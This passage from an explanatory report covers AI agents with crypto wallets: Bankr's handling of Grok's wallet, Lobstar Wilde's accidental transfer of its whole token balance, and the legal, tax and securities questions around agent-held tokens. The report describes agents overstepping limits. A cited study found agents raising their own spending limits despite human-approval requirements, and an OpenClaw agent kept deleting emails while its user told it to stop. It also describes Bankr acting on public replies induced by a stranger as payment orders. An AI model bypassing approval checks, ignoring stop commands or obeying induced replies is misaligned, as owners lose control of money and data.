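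It was also odd for Bankr to settle the matter with DRB's holders, because the missing money had come from Grok's wallet and owning DRB gave them no claim on that wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* does list them among those harmed, and the sudden sale briefly lowered the value of their tokens. These accounts do not mention xAI as a party to the discussion.

### New spending limits

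After the loss, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also told users they could stop Bankr from acting on replies on X and restrict the keys that other programs use to send it requests.

Bankr's help page *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. The per-transaction limit would have blocked the May transfer, and moving $174,000 under the 24-hour limit would have taken almost a year. Users can also pause all outgoing payments or restrict them to a list of approved recipients. Similar controls could have limited aixbt's loss.

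*I-HITL*, a 2026 paper by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale, showed in tests that some agents can raise their own spending limits even when the wallet provider requires a person's approval.

The owner of a Bankr account can log in, set its limits and notice when something goes wrong. Nobody is known to have done this for Grok's wallet, so it depends on whatever defaults and special rules Bankr applies.

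### Who could move the money

After the May loss, Bankr said that the wallet belonged with Grok's X account, "so whoever controls that account controls the wallet". It added that Bankr "doesn't custody it or hold keys" and that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. The first claim is true in the sense that anyone who could log in as Grok could presumably have managed the wallet through Bankr's website. But the person who took the 3 billion DRB did not control the account. Bankr's software made the transfer because it accepted a public reply as proof of what the account's owner wanted.

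| Party | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Bankr | Decide which posts count as orders, ignore the account and have payments signed |
| Privy | Cut off access in an emergency, but by its own account not move the money alone |
| X | Suspend the account or change who can log in to it |
| xAI | Change how Grok replies, and use the wallet if its staff have the login |
| A stranger | Add tokens or trigger a fee payout, and move money if Bankr accepts a reply that the stranger has induced |

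Bankr's claim to hold no keys also conflicts with Base's documentation, which describes Bankr as storing and managing the keys of its agent wallets. Privy's technical documents suggest a way to reconcile the two. Privy says it creates each private key inside sealed hardware, called a trusted execution environment, and splits it into two shares, neither of which is enough to sign a payment. In its standard wallets, the user has to log in before the hardware can combine the shares.

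But Privy also offers "server wallets", which a developer can operate without the user taking part in each payment, and according to its 2025 article, Bankr used this kind. The developer's server can approve payments from these wallets with a separate authorisation key, which Privy says only the developer's app has. Bankr might therefore be able to make the sealed hardware use the private key without having a copy of it. Privy's general documents do not show how Bankr configured Grok's wallet, but this arrangement would explain how payments went out in March 2025 and May 2026 without anyone logging in as Grok.

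Bankr's power was clearest when it ignored Grok's replies, which cut the account off from the normal way of spending its own money. Bankr restored access by dropping that rule, and neither change required the account owner's consent. Someone logged in as Grok might have got around the block by using Bankr's website or exporting the private key, which Privy's system supports, but it is unclear whether Bankr offered this option for Grok's wallet.

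X may be able to decide who can reach the money in a login-based wallet, because a social platform can usually reset a password or lock an owner out. Hackers could gain the same access by taking over the X account, as they did with Andy Ayrey's. X could also hamper Bankr, whose account it briefly suspended in October 2025.

xAI could have prevented the May reply by training Grok not to write messages that look like payment orders, or by filtering them out before they appeared. It had less reason to do so than Bankr, because it had never connected Grok to a wallet. Bankr had made that connection from outside by reading Grok's posts. If xAI's staff had the account's login, they could presumably also have moved the money to safety or given it away, but there is no public sign that they did either.

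Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *X's AI tool Grok now allows users to buy or lend crypto* that the payments company MoonPay had launched its wallet tool inside Grok in August 2026. Users can choose to make crypto transactions with the tool, which is separate from the wallet that holds the DRB fees.

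## Lobstar Wilde, an agent that gave away its tokens by mistake

The agent Lobstar Wilde, which could sign its own payments, gave away all its tokens ten weeks before a stranger got 3 billion tokens out of Grok's wallet. Nobody had attacked Lobstar Wilde. On 22 February 2026, a man on X asked it for 4 SOL, about $320, and it sent him 52.4 million tokens that news reports valued at up to $441,000. He sold them for about $40,000.

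### An agent with $50,000 and few restrictions

The agent belonged to Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had been head of AI at Cline, a coding agent startup. He told its story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (2026), which he published under the name pashpashpash. For several weeks he had kept the agent away from money and from everyone but himself. Then he got bored and gave it SOL worth $50,000, an X account and access to trading services.

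Pash built the agent on OpenClaw, free software that runs on a user's own machine and connects a language model to chat apps, files and other programs. The agent did not need his approval for each payment. He could presumably have moved the money too, since he ran the software and had set up the wallet.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash announced the wallet on 20 February, with instructions to turn the $50,000 into $1 million and make no mistakes. He also argued that developers should shape an agent's personality and desires instead of telling it what not to do.

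Pash writes that he told Lobstar Wilde to be itself and have fun, and the only trades he describes are purchases of its own token. But reporters called it a trading bot because of the $1 million goal. Kevin Xu, the chief executive of Alpha AI, had pursued the same goal more seriously with an earlier version of OpenClaw. ForkLog reports that Xu's agent used 25 strategies, produced more than 3,000 reports and lost all the money.

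Lobstar Wilde gained thousands of followers within hours. Strangers created a token called LOBSTAR, sent the agent about 5% of the supply and named its wallet as the recipient of trading fees. Truth Terminal had received similar gifts, but Lobstar Wilde also earned fees for as long as people traded the token.

The agent soon began tipping people who begged in its replies. Pash traces this to its reading of Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, a book about the need to squander excess wealth. The agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to a beggar and mock them in a post. The posts attracted traders, whose fees went back into the agent's wallet.

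### How the agent lost track of its tokens

A language model remembers earlier conversations only if the surrounding software supplies them as text. According to Pash, OpenClaw keeps a transcript of the current conversation and a set of notes on disk, which it loads at the start of every session and the agent can search. One of the notes, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality.

When a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. Just before that, it prompts the model to save anything important to the notes. On 22 February, this safeguard never ran:

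1. The name of a tool in the transcript exceeded a 200-character limit set by the company supplying the model. The company's server rejected every request containing that transcript, and the agent did nothing for more than six hours.
2. Pash tried to compact the conversation. Compaction needs the model to write the summary, so it failed with the same error.
3. He started a new session, which loaded the notes but not the old conversation. The notes did not mention the gift of LOBSTAR.
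4. He told the agent to catch up by reading its earlier conversations. It picked up the habit of tipping beggars, but not the fact that it already owned about 52 million tokens.
5. An X user called Treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus "due to a lobster like you" and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR for him.
6. It checked its balance only after the purchase, and took all 52 million tokens to be what it had just bought.
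7. It sent him the whole balance.

The conversation in which the agent learned of the gift no longer loaded, but Pash also says the agent read the old transcripts with a tool for searching past sessions. The agent may therefore have been able to find out about the gift, and may have looked for how to behave but not for what it owned.

It could also have caught the mistake without remembering anything. At the time of the transfer, $300 would have bought roughly 63,000 tokens, and the balance was more than 800 times that.

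Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, recommends making agents verify the state of their wallets whenever a session restarts. That would have helped only if the agent had remembered the balance it found. The agent read its balance correctly before paying, but it didn't have the balance from before the purchase, which it could have subtracted to find out how much it had bought. A limit on the value of each payment would have stopped the transfer however bad the agent's memory was.

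Even a successful compaction might not have preserved the information. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces an account by another OpenClaw user, Summer Yue, who had asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and wait for approval. Yue's inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped the instruction to wait. The agent kept deleting emails while Yue repeatedly told it to stop.

### A decimal error or a stunt

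Before Pash published his explanation, an X user called Branch proposed a different one. Blockchains store token amounts as whole numbers of tiny units, which software converts using the token's number of decimal places. Branch suggested that the agent had tried to send 52,439 LOBSTAR, worth about 4 SOL, but had used the wrong number of decimal places and sent 1,000 times as many.

Branch's post, reproduced by HodlFM, says LOBSTAR has six decimal places and USDC has nine. In fact USDC has six on Solana, but SOL has nine, so software that treated LOBSTAR as SOL could have made this error.

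The larger problem for the decimal-error theory is that the agent sent its entire balance. If it had multiplied a tip by 1,000, the result would have matched that balance only by coincidence. Pash's account explains the match, because in it the agent used its balance as the amount to send. The decimal error and the memory failure are therefore rival explanations, although Chloe lists them as two faults in the same chain. The agent meant to send 52,439 tokens under the first explanation and 52,439,283 under the second.

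Others suspected that Pash had staged the transfer. *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* (Godbole, 2026) quotes a user who called it "a wild publicity" and noted that the recipient had quickly moved the proceeds to another wallet that already held $50,000. Yet *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* (Oramas, 2026) reports that Treasure David had asked people on X for money to pay the transaction fee before he sold. If both wallets were his, he was not as poor as he claimed, but that does not show a connection to Pash.

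Pash did have something to gain from staging the mistake, since the tokens had been a gift and the agent's wallet earned fees on the trading that followed. But the recipient's sale helped push LOBSTAR's market capitalisation down to around $600,000, which could have made the token worthless. An accomplice could have avoided that risk by keeping the tokens while the joke spread.

An accident is more likely, though much of the evidence comes from Pash. A purchase of about $300 on the ledger just before the transfer would support his account. The ledger could also show whether any of Pash's wallets had ever sent money to the recipient's. It could not show who had signed the transfer, so the best evidence would be the session's full log.

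The agent meant to send Treasure David its usual tip of about $300, but sent much more because it was wrong about its own balance. Several descriptions of the incident blame the request instead. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, an AI-generated entry in a register of incidents, attributes the loss to the agent misinterpreting a plea for a small donation, though the agent understood the plea well enough to answer that it would laugh if the uncle died. Chloe treats the case partly as social engineering, in which someone manipulates a target into handing over money.

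### What the tokens were worth

The tokens were probably worth less than the reported $441,788 when the agent sent them. In a post afterwards, the agent put the amount at "a quarter million dollars". ForkLog also gives about $250,000 at the time of the transfer, and $440,000 when it published its article, after the price had recovered. HodlFM and Godbole give $441,788 as the value shown with the transaction. Websites that display transactions often convert tokens at the current price, so the figure could have risen after the transfer.

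The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes. His $40,000 was 9% of the higher valuation and 16% of the lower one.

| | Price per token | Value of the 52.4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the transfer, according to early reports | $0.0048 | $250,000 |
| In the widely quoted valuation | $0.0084 | $441,788 |
| What the recipient received | $0.0008 on average | $40,000 |
| At the token's peak, on 23 February | $0.0153 | $804,000 |
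| About four months later | $0.0003 | $17,000 |

ForkLog attributes the low proceeds to thin liquidity. Other sellers may also have driven the price down. The recipient's average sale price implies a market capitalisation of about $760,000, not far above the reported low of $600,000, so much of the fall may have come before he sold. Anyone watching the ledger could have seen that a stranger had received 5% of the supply, and sold in the several minutes before he did.

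LOBSTAR recovered just as fast. Its market capitalisation was above $11 million the next day, and SolanaFloor valued the tokens that the recipient had sold at almost $550,000, though again only on paper. By that summer, they would have been worth less than half of what he got for them, even on paper. The last two rows of the table use prices from CoinMarketCap's *Lobstar price*.

Pash's figure of $450,000 overstates the loss, because his agent had paid nothing for most of the tokens and could not have sold them quickly for anywhere near that amount. The mistaken transfer did not include the $50,000 in SOL that Pash had put in.

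### How the mistake paid for itself

The agent's post about its mistake had 600,000 views by the end of the day. Pash writes that every insult generated trading and every trade generated fees. By that evening, the wallet held more than $300,000, six times what he had put in.

SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours. Fees of 0.6% on that volume would account for the whole $250,000 increase, so the claim is plausible. But Pash does not break down the $300,000, and some of it may have been LOBSTAR tokens valued at their quoted price.

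The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Lobstar Wilde agent accumulates $1.1M in wallet, heavily invested in Lobstar token* (2026) gives a much higher figure of $1.1 million within 24 hours of the agent's activation, including $661,000 in LOBSTAR. If this is correct, the agent had met its $1 million goal on paper before it gave the tokens away. But the article does not explain where the other $439,000 came from, and Pash, who had every reason to mention such a success, describes a much smaller fortune.

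The agent spent some of its income hiring strangers for odd tasks, at about $500 each. A man in Washington sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, and a man in Utah climbed a mountain in the snow and wrote about what he imagined was on the other side. The agent refused to pay three people who had faked their evidence with AI-generated images or pictures from Google.

The agent was still active when Pash wrote his retrospective, but little public record exists of what it did after February 2026. Its income must have shrunk, because about four months later people were trading only about $57,000 worth of LOBSTAR a day. At 0.6%, that would bring in about $340 a day, too little to pay for one of its tasks. The token's market capitalisation was then about $323,000, down 98% from its peak.

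### Tokens around other OpenClaw agents

Lobstar Wilde was one of a great many OpenClaw agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released the software in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD* (2026), he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw two days later. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates that it had more than 2 million monthly users by March, and describes an add-on that lets agents make small payments and use trading services on two blockchains. Most users did not need a wallet, and the number of agents that had one is unknown.

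People started making tokens about OpenClaw before Lobstar Wilde existed. During the January renaming, scammers took over the project's old accounts and used them to promote a fake token called CLAWD. *Mentioning 'bitcoin' or crypto on AI agent OpenClaw's Discord* (Malwa, 2026) reports that the token briefly reached a market capitalisation of $16 million. Digital Watch's *Strict ban on crypto references introduced by OpenClaw* reports that the price plunged after Steinberger denied any involvement. Like the hackers who launched a token from Andy Ayrey's account, the scammers needed only a trusted name, not an agent or a wallet.

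Crypto promoters then harassed Steinberger for weeks, and he nearly deleted the project. He banned all mention of crypto on its Discord server, where moderators removed one user for proposing to use Bitcoin's block count as a clock. CoinDesk also reports that a researcher found 386 malicious add-ons for OpenClaw agents, many aimed at crypto traders. An agent with a wallet could therefore lose money through a malicious add-on as well as by mistake.

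Lobstar Wilde's success brought imitations too. CoinGecko lists a token called LobstoneWilde with a market capitalisation of about $3,800, and Bitquery's *LOBSTARWILDE (Lobstar Wilde) Token on Solana* puts another at about $2,400. The agent's name alone was evidently not enough to make a token valuable. LOBSTAR also benefited from the agent buying it, giving it away and earning fees from it.

There is much less evidence of OpenClaw agents launching tokens themselves. ClawnchLab, which *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists as an "agent token launchpad", offered to help them do so. Its existence shows that someone expected demand, but not how many agents used it or what their tokens were worth. It would also be hard to tell which launches were an agent's idea, because the ledger looks the same whether an agent creates a token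 unprompted or on its owner's orders.

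## Who owns the money in law and who answers for it

Only human beings and legally recognised organisations, such as companies, can own property, sign contracts or sue. Lobstar Wilde is neither, so if anybody had a legal claim against Treasure David for the 52.4 million tokens, it was Nik Pash. If the money in an agent's wallet belongs to anyone, it belongs to a person or an organisation, even when only the agent can move it.

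### Why an AI cannot own its tokens

The law professor Shawn Bayern, in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), treats legal personhood as the capacity to perform basic legal functions, such as owning property, entering contracts and being sued. Personhood has little to do with intelligence, since a shell company with no staff has this capacity and the most capable language model does not.

The Cayman Islands lawyer Jason Ta (2025), in *Cayman Islands Trends and Developments*, calls it "the better view" that an AI cannot hold legal ownership unless it counts as the agent or extension of someone else. In law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal. Even if the AI counted as an agent or extension, the tokens would belong to the principal.

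A court deciding who owned the tokens in Truth Terminal's wallet in late 2024 would probably start with Andy Ayrey, because he held the key and the senders had given the tokens up. The case for his ownership is strongest for Marc Andreessen's bitcoin, since Andreessen has said that the grant was equivalent to sending Ayrey the money. The memecoin promoters wanted the bot to have their tokens, but a bot cannot own property, so their gifts would have to go to someone else or fail.

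Ayrey might instead have held the tokens on trust. A trustee is the legal owner of property but must use it for someone else's benefit. In October 2024, Ayrey said he would pass the wallet to an entity designed to meet the bot's needs, which sounds a little like a trustee's promise. But English-style trust law generally requires a beneficiary who can go to court, except when the trust is charitable. A chatbot cannot go to court, so a trust for Truth Terminal's benefit would probably fail. If the senders had created the trust, the tokens would normally go back to them, which would be hard with hundreds of anonymous donors.

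The difference matters if Ayrey goes bankrupt or dies. His creditors and heirs could claim tokens that he owned outright but generally not tokens that he held on a valid trust. In a similar case in 2020, after the exchange Cryptopia failed, New Zealand's High Court decided that cryptoassets can be property and that Cryptopia had held coins on trust for its customers, who were legal persons, unlike Truth Terminal.

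An organisation could also own the tokens, but only once it existed and someone had transferred them to it. It is harder to say who owns the tokens in Grok's wallet, because a recipient can normally refuse a gift and xAI never publicly accepted this one. So it is unclear who had the right to settle the dispute over the missing 20% of the wallet's DRB.

### A trust, a foundation or a company

Some jurisdictions let people set up a trust for a purpose instead of a beneficiary, or a foundation with no owners. *DAO Legal Forms Around the World* (Reiser, 2026) lists Guernsey's purpose trust and the Cayman Islands' foundation company among the forms that DAOs commonly use, though neither fits them perfectly. Either could hold a wallet for a purpose such as keeping a model running and publishing what it writes.

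| Vehicle | Who may direct the assets | Who can enforce the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose trust in Guernsey | The trustees, within the terms of the trust | An enforcer, who cannot also be a trustee |
| Cayman foundation company without members | The directors, under the company's constitution | A supervisor, and anyone else to whom the constitution gives that right |
| Ordinary company | The directors | The shareholders, who can usually also change the purpose |
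| DAO | Token holders by vote, or whoever holds the keys | Token holders, if a court recognises their rights |

The AI does not appear in the table. The people who run any of these vehicles could adopt a rule to follow the model's output, but they would still have to refuse an instruction to break the law. Ta recommends the foundation company for AI because its founders can adapt its governance to "AI-driven decision-making" and it can sign contracts and deal with banks. Ta's firm practises in the Cayman Islands, so it has an interest in recommending this vehicle.

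An ordinary company is the worst fit for an AI that is supposed to "own itself", because shareholders own the company and can generally close it and keep what is left. A purpose trust or foundation has no shareholders, but its founder may still choose both the people who run it and the people who supervise them. If Ayrey appointed one friend as director and another as supervisor, the supervisor probably wouldn't take the director to court, even with the legal power to do so.

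A DAO's token holders may care more about the price of their tokens than about the agent. If nobody has registered the DAO as a legal entity, a court may also treat its members as partners who are personally liable for its debts.

### A company with no members

Bayern thinks American law already lets people go further and remove the humans altogether. He first proposed this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), arguing that bitcoin allowed software to do business without relying on a bank or on any person's finances. His technique uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come from a contract called an operating agreement:

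1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware and intellectual property to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The LLC would then own the wallet, and nobody inside it would have the right to overrule the software. The software would still not be a legal person, but it would have what Bayern calls "a very close surrogate". The LLC would remain subject to outside law, so people could sue it and the state could dissolve it. It would also need a way to hire a lawyer, since a defendant who never answers a lawsuit can lose automatically. Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer in advance.

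The main objection, made by the lawyer Matthew Scherer, is that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left, even if a statute's wording seemed to permit it, because that would defeat the statute's purpose. Bayern replies that single-member companies also once looked like a loophole and are now routine.

Bayern also has a fallback in which the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each LLC would have a member, but no human would control either. Ordinary American corporations cannot vote their own shares when they hold them through a company they control. Typical LLC statutes contain no such ban, and Bayern's scheme doesn't need the two LLCs to vote anyway. Another option is to keep human members but require so many of them to agree that they can hardly ever change anything.

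These fallbacks weaken Scherer's objection considerably. A court that rejected memberless LLCs would still need a reason to reject two companies owning each other. Bayern adds that his technique needs to work in only one state, because other states normally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. He accepts that legislators could close the loophole.

Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agrees in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that the technique works but is appalled by it, writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the ideas behind it. LoPucki objects to the result rather than to Bayern's reading of the statutes. Bayern defers discussion of the dangers.

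A third critic, Lauren Scholz, has suggested that an agreement to follow software might be too vague to enforce. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts, and that the founder can make the agreement as precise as necessary. Precision would be difficult for a persona like Truth Terminal, though, because the agreement would have to specify who asks the model a question and which of its possible answers counts. If the LLC had to do whatever Truth Terminal posted, Ayrey would in effect run the LLC by choosing which drafts to post.

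*Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, Häusermann's Swiss-law response to Bayern, defines an autonomous system as one that can operate a legal entity without human intervention. Truth Terminal did not meet that standard, though the sealed software behind TEE_HEE came closer.

### Tax on tokens that nobody could sell

Ta asks who should pay the tax if an AI cannot own assets, but doesn't answer the question. In New Zealand, where Ayrey comes from, Inland Revenue's guidance *Income tax* (2021) covers airdrops, which it describes as free tokens that people distribute mainly to publicise a new coin, particularly among influencers. The tokens that promoters sent to Truth Terminal fit this description well.

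According to Inland Revenue, a person acquires airdropped tokens on gaining control of them, which normally means holding the private key. Receiving them is taxable if the person runs a crypto business, is carrying out a scheme to make a profit, provided services in return, or gets airdrops so regularly that they look like income. In other cases, only a later sale may be taxable, mainly if the person acquired the tokens to sell them.

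Suppose someone receives 1 million tokens when the last traded price is $1, but can sell them all for only $100,000. The table assumes a flat tax rate of 39%, New Zealand's top rate for individuals in 2024, and no other income.

| Tax treatment | Tax on receipt | Tax on sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt and sale both taxable, in different tax years | $390,000 | $0, plus an unused loss of $900,000 | $390,000 |
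| Receipt and sale both taxable, in the same tax year | – | – | $39,000 |
| Only the sale taxable | $0 | $39,000 | $39,000 |
| Neither taxable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the first row, the recipient owes $390,000 in tax but has raised only $100,000 from the sale. Inland Revenue lets people who have paid tax on receipt deduct the taxed value when they sell, so the sale produces a loss of $900,000. That loss could save up to $351,000 in tax, but only if the recipient has other income to set it against. Selling within the same tax year avoids the problem, because the loss cancels most of the income in that year.

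The recipient could also argue that the tokens were never worth $1 million. The accountancy firm BDO writes in *How does cryptocurrency get taxed in New Zealand?* that rewards for staking (locking up coins to help run a blockchain) are generally taxable at their New Zealand dollar value when received. If the same rule applies to taxable gifts, the dispute is about what "value" means. The paper value is easy to check, but it assumes a sale that could never happen.

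Even if Ayrey was a New Zealand tax resident, it is unclear which row would apply to him. Promoters sent the bot more than 300 different tokens within two weeks, which looks regular, and some of them hoped for a mention in return. But most were strangers sending unrequested gifts. Inland Revenue gives the example of Beth, who receives tokens only because she already holds another coin and owes no tax even when she sells them.

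If receiving the tokens was taxable, Ayrey's sale of Fartcoin in January 2025 helped, because it raised cash in the same New Zealand tax year as the October gifts. The main danger would have been owing tax on tokens he could not sell, such as the BORI. The foundation he announced in January would not normally cancel tax already due on gifts he had received personally in October.

### When promoting a token falls under securities law

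The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, which include shares, bonds and "investment contracts". Under the Supreme Court's 1946 *Howey* decision, people enter an investment contract when they put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. Anyone selling such a contract to the public must register the sale or qualify for an exemption.

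On 27 February 2025, staff in one of the SEC's divisions said in the *Staff Statement on Meme Coins* that typical memecoins do not meet this test. Buyers do not pool their money for a promoter to develop anything, and the price depends on speculation and mood. Even a promoter who hypes a coin on social media and gets it listed on exchanges is probably not making the kind of managerial effort the test requires. The staff concluded that federal securities law does not protect people who buy memecoins.

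The SEC staff's statement on memecoins had no legal force, and it did not cover products labelled memecoins merely to avoid the law. It also left fraud to other agencies. Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, noted that it was still unclear who would oversee these coins.

A year later, the Commission replaced its staff's view with an interpretation that took effect on 23 March 2026. *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (SEC and CFTC, 2026) classifies memecoins as "digital collectibles", along with digital artworks and trading cards, and says that they are not themselves securities. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) agreed to apply its own law consistently with the interpretation, but judges still have to follow *Howey*.

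Under the interpretation, a collectible can become part of an investment contract if its issuer attracts buyers by promising work that will earn them a profit. The promise must reach buyers before or during the sale, and it counts for more if it includes a detailed plan with milestones and funding. Promises by unconnected third parties don't count unless the issuer authorised or colluded in them.

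GOAT was probably not a security, since a stranger created it and the bot endorsed it without promising to do any work. The ai16z token looks much more like one. Contributors pooled their SOL in a fund, and the project told them that AI Marc would invest it. People had to build, run and supervise AI Marc, which weakens any argument that profits would come from software rather than from "the efforts of others". Buyers of Virtuals' agent tokens also heard about future earnings and buybacks, so the answer may vary by agent.

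It probably makes little difference whether a person or a model writes the promises. Under the interpretation, buyers can reasonably rely on what they read on an issuer's official social media accounts. A company that lets an AI post from such an account would have trouble disowning a post on the grounds that no employee wrote it.

### Fraud and manipulation

Lying about a memecoin can still be illegal. Under the interpretation, nearly any crypto asset that is not a security could count as a commodity. The law firm Cahill notes in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* that the CFTC can take enforcement action over ordinary crypto trades, not just futures and other derivatives. A trader who bought Russell, spammed Truth Terminal until it mentioned the coin, and then sold could in principle face a manipulation case. The agency would have to prove the trader's intent, and the trader could argue that everyone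 on X was free to write to the bot.

Punishing fraud after it happens does not provide supervision of a market. Congress considered broader rules in the Clarity Act, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026).

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation fits this kind of promotion more closely. Under its rules, a person commits market manipulation by buying a crypto asset, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. This applies to assets that trade on an EU platform or that someone has applied to list there, even if the person lives outside the EU. The rule took effect on 30 December 2024, too late to cover the GOAT endorsement and the Russell trades, but an agent's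 operator who did this today would risk liability.

New Zealand's Fair Trading Act forbids misleading conduct in trade, regardless of the product. A token buyer suing under it would have to show that the operator was acting in trade, which is debatable for an art project, and that a particular statement was misleading.

Fraud is harder to prove when an agent posts without approval, because many fraud rules require the defendant to have known that a statement was false or to have been reckless about it. Ayrey read Truth Terminal's posts before they went out, so a court could ask what he knew. If Lobstar Wilde had invented a partnership to promote its token, Pash might have learned about it at the same time as everyone else. A regulator could still argue that it was reckless to give the agent an account, a wallet and few restrictions, and that argument would get stronger each time the agent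 posted something false and Pash left it running.

### Did Ayrey have to disclose anything?

Protos claimed in October 2024 that Ayrey, as the owner of the assets, had legal duties concerning the promotion of securities and derivatives, dealings with sanctioned parties, truth in advertising and "other public disclosure obligations". It did not cite any law.

Protos was right to look to Ayrey, since nobody can fine a chatbot and he had approved the posts. But people who own an asset do not usually have to make public disclosures about it. American securities law requires people to disclose payments for promoting a security, but it was uncertain whether GOAT was a security when Protos wrote its article, and the SEC's later position makes it unlikely. There is also no evidence that Ayrey dealt with anyone under sanctions.

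The claim is strongest on truth in advertising. Under American consumer law, people who endorse a product should disclose connections with the seller that the audience would not expect, including free samples. Ayrey is not known to have owned any GOAT on the night of the endorsement. Once strangers had given him some, he had a personal interest in every further post about the coin. He disclosed the holding within two weeks of the launch, so any breach would probably have involved posts made after he received the coins and before he disclosed them. A regulator would first have to show that gifts from holders created a connection with a seller.

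### Court rulings on agent tokens

The closest thing to a ruling on an agent token concerns GRIFFAIN, the token of a platform for AI agents on Solana. On 30 January 2025, investor Diego Aguilar sued the company behind Pump.fun over losses on GRIFFAIN and two other coins. He argued that every token created on the platform was a security, according to The Block's *Investor sues Pump.fun for losses on 'highly-volatile' memecoins, alleging securities violations*. Four weeks later, the SEC's staff took nearly the opposite view of memecoins.

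Aguilar's side later added Solana Labs and the Solana Foundation, two organisations behind the blockchain, as defendants, and alleged racketeering and the running of an illegal digital casino. Law360's *Aguilar v. Baton Corporation Ltd. d/b/a Pump.Fun et al* records that in March 2026 Pump.fun and the other defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. On 31 August the judge dismissed the securities claims against the Solana organisations, which Solana Compass' *Federal Judge Clears Solana Labs and Foundation from Burwick Law's Class-Action Lawsuit* attributes to the *Howey* test. The order helps companies that supply a blockchain, but it did not decide whether someone who promotes an agent token is liable to its buyers.

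A court could have answered that question in the ai16z lawsuit, but Shaw Walters settled the case. Private investors brought both cases. Press coverage of GOAT, ai16z, aixbt and DRB mentions no enforcement action by a regulator, though one may have gone unreported.
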